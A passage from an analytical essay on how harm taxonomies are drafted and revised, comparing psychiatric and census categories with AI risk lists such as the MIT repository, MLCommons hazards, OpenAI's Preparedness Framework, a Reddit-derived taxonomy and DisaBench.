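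Changing a central classification can also affect the many institutions that rely on it. Drescher argues that after 1973, governments, armies and schools gradually lost their medical excuse for discriminating against gay people. If many care agencies used the same harm list, a family that got the list changed would also help clients it had never met.

Bowker and Star recommend that designers record who made each classification and whom it affected, so that later users can revisit it, and that they look closely at who ends up under "other". They don't claim that visibility is always good, and the Census Bureau makes a similar point in its drafts. It argues that earlier governments used census data to intern Japanese Americans during the Second World War and to watch Arab Americans after the attacks of September 2001. Critics doubt that this is the administration's real motive, and a statistician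 would add that removing the census question also removes evidence of discrimination. The danger is still real. A care agency that records which clients are frightened of strangers will hold a list of vulnerable people, which it would have to protect carefully.

### Exclusions that left no record

Historians know about these cases because somebody named the problem and kept pressing. If an official list left out 100 groups with a good claim to a category, perhaps 20 would manage to put the claim into words, and ten of those would succeed. The other 80 would appear in no petition, comment or set of minutes, so the archives would show a success rate of one in two when the true rate was one in ten.

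There may also be a bias in the opposite direction, making an estimate of the average wait much too long. People rarely write histories of omissions that a committee quickly noticed and corrected, so the well-known cases may be unusually slow. These histories show that adding a missing category can take decades, but not how often it does.

Zachar and Kendler (2012) conclude in *The removal of Pluto from the class of planets* that a series of protests, rather than any single discovery, set off the psychiatrists' reconsideration of homosexuality. Studies by Hooker and by the sex researcher Alfred Kinsey were available for both the 1968 revision of the manual and the 1973 decision, but only the 1973 decision followed disruption of the annual meetings. Protest was not the only difference, because younger leaders had also been rising in the association and psychiatry was facing wider criticism.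 The committees still mattered, since they turned the activists' demand into a definition that most members would accept. A care agency could have equally good revision committees, but few of its clients could organise a protest to make it use them.

Written records of refusals would at least help later investigators. OMB's 1997 notice records that a few people asked for categories called "human" or "American", and that some wanted the government to collect no data on race. Anyone can now see that OMB received these requests and did not adopt them. If the care agency throws away the forms it rejects, someone who studies its harm list in twenty years will find only the categories it accepted.

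## How have published lists of AI harms changed, and who changed them?

Lists of AI harms are much younger than the psychiatric manual or the American race categories. Unlike the harm ontology of a verified system, they contain names and descriptions instead of variables, so editing them doesn't invalidate any proofs. If a first draft keeps its influence even in lists that are this easy to change, it would probably keep more in a verified system.

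| List | Earlier version | Later version | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | 2024: 7 domains, 23 subdomains | 2026: 7 domains, 24 subdomains | The MIT team |
| MLCommons hazard categories | April 2024: 13 categories | December 2024: 12 categories | An MLCommons working group |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023: 4 tracked categories | April 2025: 3 tracked categories, without persuasion | OpenAI |
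| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | 2024: 8 practices | 2026: bans added on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | European Parliament and Council |

### More entries under the same headings

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks that other people have described. According to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, researchers made the first version by searching more than 17,000 records, finding 43 existing frameworks and extracting over 700 risks. They sorted these risks with methods adapted from two earlier frameworks, one of which was a Google DeepMind taxonomy with six main groups. According to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), the MIT team made minor changes to the six groups and added a seventh, for failures and limitations of AI systems themselves.

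The MIT AI Risk Initiative planned in *Repository Updates* (2024) to add new frameworks every quarter of 2025 and to change its definitions where the new frameworks required it. Its *Repository Update* (2025) announced Version 4 that December, with nine more frameworks and about 200 more risk categories. The repository now has over 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, according to the initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* The number of risks has more than doubled, but the list still has seven domains and has gained only one subdomain, for risks that arise when several AI systems interact.

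The original headings may have been broad enough to cover almost all the risks added later. Or people who sort new risks into existing categories may seldom conclude that they need another one. A second team could test this by sorting the same 1,700 risks without seeing MIT's headings. The answer matters beyond MIT because the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that policymakers and companies around the world use its resources.

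The frameworks in Version 4 came from government and industry reports, journal articles, conference papers and preprints. If a relative is upset about a care scheduler, her complaint can enter the list this way only after somebody publishes a framework that mentions it.

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, uses its hazard categories to decide which dangerous requests to test chatbots on. A trial version in April 2024 named 13 categories but had tests for only seven. The first full version, that December, had 12, because a working group moved election advice into a broader category for specialised advice. The group's members came from companies, universities and civil society.

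OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities that the company measures before it releases a model. The first version tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the list to biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It said it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning. The same version set criteria for tracked categories, which persuasion would have to meet to return to the list. Among other things, the harm has to be measurable and severe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

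The EU AI Act has two lists, with different rules for amending them. One names high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, which are legal but carry extra duties. Under Article 7, the European Commission can add a use without a new law, unless the Parliament or the Council objects. But the use must fall within one of the eight areas already on the list and be at least as risky as the uses already there. The original entries therefore set the standard for later ones. The Commission must consider changes to individual uses every year and changes to the eight areas every four years.

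Adding a new area requires a new law, as does any change to the separate list of prohibited practices. The Parliament and the Council changed that list in 2026 with the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus's bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material take effect in December 2026.

OpenAI dropped persuasion 16 months after listing it, so an original category can disappear quickly when the body in charge wants to remove it. However, MIT, MLCommons and OpenAI each controlled the revision of a list it had written, as the White House budget office did with the race categories. The AI Act is a partial exception. Although the Commission proposed the law and can add high-risk uses, other institutions can block those additions.

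These lists are also too new to show slow change. The oldest of the four dates from 2023, while American officials took 47 years to add a Middle Eastern or North African category. If each annual review had a 5% chance of adding a particular missing harm, the harm would still be missing after three reviews about 86% of the time, and with a 20% chance, about 51% of the time. Its absence after three years would therefore be only weak evidence of a poor revision process.

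### What researchers and developers leave out

The MIT team also measured how many of the 23 subdomains in its list each earlier framework covered. According to *MIT researchers release a repository of AI risks* (2024), a news report on the launch, the average framework mentioned 34% of them, or about eight. The most comprehensive mentioned 70%, or about 16, and nearly a quarter mentioned fewer than 20%. Some of these gaps must be deliberate, since a framework about privacy has no reason to cover weapons. But a first drafter who relied on one published framework would probably miss most of the risks other people had identified.

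Rao and colleagues studied model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 cards, of which 64,116 (14%) had a section on risks. Of those sections, 52,983 contained only the default template's request for details. Altogether, 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates.

In 2022, 17% of cards had a risk section. Rao and colleagues suspect that developers increasingly adapt existing models and reuse the original risk section. A first draft can last without anyone defending it against critics if thousands of people copy it without much thought.

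The researchers then compared three sources: 37,401 mentions of risk by developers, 967 risks from MIT's repository, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to sort the developers' mentions and the incidents into MIT's seven domains. In a test on risks that the MIT team had already sorted by hand, GPT-4o chose the same domain 83% of the time. The next table gives the results for five of the domains.

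| MIT domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the developers' remaining risks concerned discrimination and toxic content (44%) or technical failures (37%). These serious problems together account for about half of the incidents, and a developer is likely to notice them while testing a model. Developers rarely mentioned fraud, which depends on what strangers later do with the model. The care agency's first drafters likewise listed the harms that were easiest for them to see.

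The incident column is an imperfect measure. Rao and colleagues point out that slow, widespread harms rarely make the news, so researchers who write about inequality may be looking further ahead than journalists. The comparison also uses MIT's categories throughout, so a harm without its own category could be filed under the nearest one and go unnoticed, as distress was in the care agency's incident log.

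### A list built from Reddit posts

*Move Fast and Mend Things* looked for such harms in online complaints. Its researchers, most of them at Google, started with 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out about 575,000 posts that described harms from AI or fears about them. It summarised each post, extracted 1.6 million short concepts such as "API token leaks", and merged similar concepts in batches of 200 until about 43,000 remained. The researchers then had the model organise the 20,000 most common concepts into a two-level hierarchy, which had 12 categories and 47 subcategories. The computing cost about $3,500.

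Two of the researchers then checked how well the new Reddit list covered MIT's 24 subdomains. They worked separately, agreed on 21 and settled the others by discussion. The list fully covered 13 subdomains, partly covered eight and did not cover three.

| Only on MIT's list | Only on the Reddit list |
|---|---|
| Concentration of power | Pay algorithms that treat gig workers unfairly |
| Environmental harm | Products that train AI on users' data without their consent |
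| Welfare and rights of AI systems | Extra work for staff whose employers adopt AI too early |
| | Grief when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion |

(The right-hand column gives the researchers' main examples, and they mention others.)

About 8,500 posts described grief over an AI companion. The number of these posts jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew an older model that many users were attached to, and again in February 2026, when it retired that model permanently. The researchers call this harm a loss of continuity and found no direct equivalent in any expert taxonomy they reviewed. It is very close to what the daughter in the home-care example is trying to report, since her mother misses a familiar carer much as these users missed a familiar voice.

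The researchers say they built the hierarchy without starting from existing taxonomies. This is true of the final stage, but at an earlier stage they drew partly on existing categories of harm to write the codes that the model used when summarising the posts. The model had probably also been trained on published taxonomies. The researchers concede that they can't tell how human analysts would have divided up the same posts.

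A list based on counting also has gaps. Some posts concerned the environment or the concentration of power, but there were too few to form a category. More than half of the 43,000 merged concepts were left out of the final stage because they were less common. In over 70% of the posts, the writer was the person harmed, so the method works best for people who can describe their own trouble online. A woman with dementia would need a relative to post for her, and a rare form of distress could still fall below the cut-off.

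The method could still help people who want a change, since their complaints would count without an organised campaign. The researchers report that the effects of product changes showed up in their data within days. They offer the method as a supplement to expert lists and interviews, which seems right because the two lists miss mostly different things.

The study is now a published taxonomy, so the MIT team could add its harms to MIT's list in the usual way. If grief over AI companions gets its own subdomain, that will be evidence that outsiders can change the headings. The team could instead enter it under "overreliance and unsafe use", which would increase the number of risks again but leave the headings unchanged.

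### Borrowed categories

Researchers who study harm often borrow a list instead of writing one. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) developed a method for anticipating harms before anyone builds a system. They wanted to involve ordinary people, partly because experts may overlook everyday consequences. In their experiment, 251 students, mostly in science and technology subjects, attended an hour's lecture on AI bias and harm. Each student then judged two short scenarios in which a biased system diagnosed diseases or screened job applicants, choosing up to two harms for each from a prepared list.

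The list came from a 2023 taxonomy by Renee Shelby and colleagues, which Tantalaki and colleagues chose because it was broad, prominent and highly cited. They left out one of its five categories, social system harms, which includes environmental damage and the reinforcement of institutional inequality. They thought such harms were too diffuse to trace to particular design decisions. This was a reasonable choice for an experiment, but the students could give opinions only on the remaining harms. As with closed survey questions, we can't learn from their answers what they would have said without a list.

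*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) ranks harms by how severe people judge them to be. It takes its categories from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents, partly because of AIAAIC's "stable harm taxonomy". It also criticises predefined checklists for failing to recognise unforeseen harms. Its software re-ranks the categories when people revise their judgements of severity, but it can't add a category. Stable categories are useful because they let people compare this year's ranking with last year's. For the same reason, American officials demanded comparable figures from anyone who proposed a new race category.

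Both projects aimed to include outsiders' views but collected them in categories that someone else had already fixed. Vei and Vakali worked on both, so the projects are not independent examples, and two projects are too few to show how common the practice is. They also borrowed from different lists, so no single first drafter benefited. The longest chain of borrowing here starts with DeepMind's taxonomy, which MIT adapted and Rao and colleagues then used to sort developers' risks.

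*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) presents HARM66+, a list of 66 types of harm in 11 categories. Other people can add types at the lower levels, but Khan and Prithula designed the categories to need minimal modification. To test the categories, they imagined removing each one and asked whether some morally important harm would then become impossible to express without losing part of its meaning. They concluded that this was true for every category.

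Passing this test shows, at most, that no category is redundant. The care agency's list would pass too, because without its categories nobody could record falls, missed medication or data breaches. The list would still lack a category for distress, because a test that only removes categories can't reveal a missing one. Khan and Prithula did look for gaps in other ways. They report that their scheme could classify all the harms in more than 1,500 AI incidents, and they also tried it on harms from 16 works of science fiction. These are better tests of completeness, although a category can pass them just by being broad.

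A fixed upper level might do the daughter little damage. HARM66+ already contains "mental health harm", which would cover her mother's distress, and someone could add a more specific type below it. A fixed lower level would cause her more trouble, because an engineer would look there for something to measure.

### Disabled contributors with a veto

*DisaBench* developed its own categories. A team at Microsoft held five one-hour online workshops with more than 100 disabled people from several parts of the world. The participants identified ways in which AI models had failed them, and the team's own testing found many of the same problems. These were refined into 12 categories over five further sessions. The team kept a category only if testers could observe the harm in a model's output and the people affected recognised it as meaningful. Disabled contributors could therefore exclude a category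 even if it was easy to measure.

Some of the resulting categories would be hard to imagine on the agency's first list. They include pity, advice to hide a disability, and "digital strain", which covers answers so long or badly laid out that they exhaust people who process text differently.

The team then put 175 prompts it had written to three language models, which gave 525 responses. Four annotators with experience of disability judged the responses, with two annotators for each. After a further rater settled the disagreements, 23.6% of the responses counted as harmful. Even questions with no hostile intent drew a harmful response 13.9% of the time. One model told a blind user who asked about cooking an egg to touch the hot pan. The team also tried two automated filters, which caught only 1% and 2% of the responses that the annotators had called harmful. These low rates are not surprising,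 because the filters' makers designed them mainly to detect abuse and hate speech, but a company that relied on the filters would have concluded that its model gave almost no harmful responses.

These figures come from a small group of annotators who often disagreed. Agreement between pairs averaged 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed most about pity and about responses that ignored a person's disability. The researchers think this is because disabled people themselves differ over what is harmful, so a larger panel might not agree any better.

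The organisers kept a good deal of control. They recruited the workshop participants through a network for disabled employees, which presumably left out most people without jobs. They also required harms to be observable in a model's output, so contributors could not insist on a category that failed this requirement. The contributors' veto could only keep categories out. Members of the team, some of them disability specialists, wrote the prompts.

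One rater settled the disagreements over 143 responses, more than a quarter of the total, and judged 86 of them safe. This rater had experience of testing AI models but not of disability. The researchers report that the rater flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the category. They also acknowledge that their employer might have a motive to describe harms in ways it can easily deal with.

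The workshops would help the care agency more than the veto. A veto would let families remove "data breaches" from the list, but they have no reason to. An hour's conversation with them before the engineers built the world model could have put distress on the first list. *DisaBench* is also a first draft. Its makers hope others will extend it, but they set no rule for who would hold the veto over a second version.
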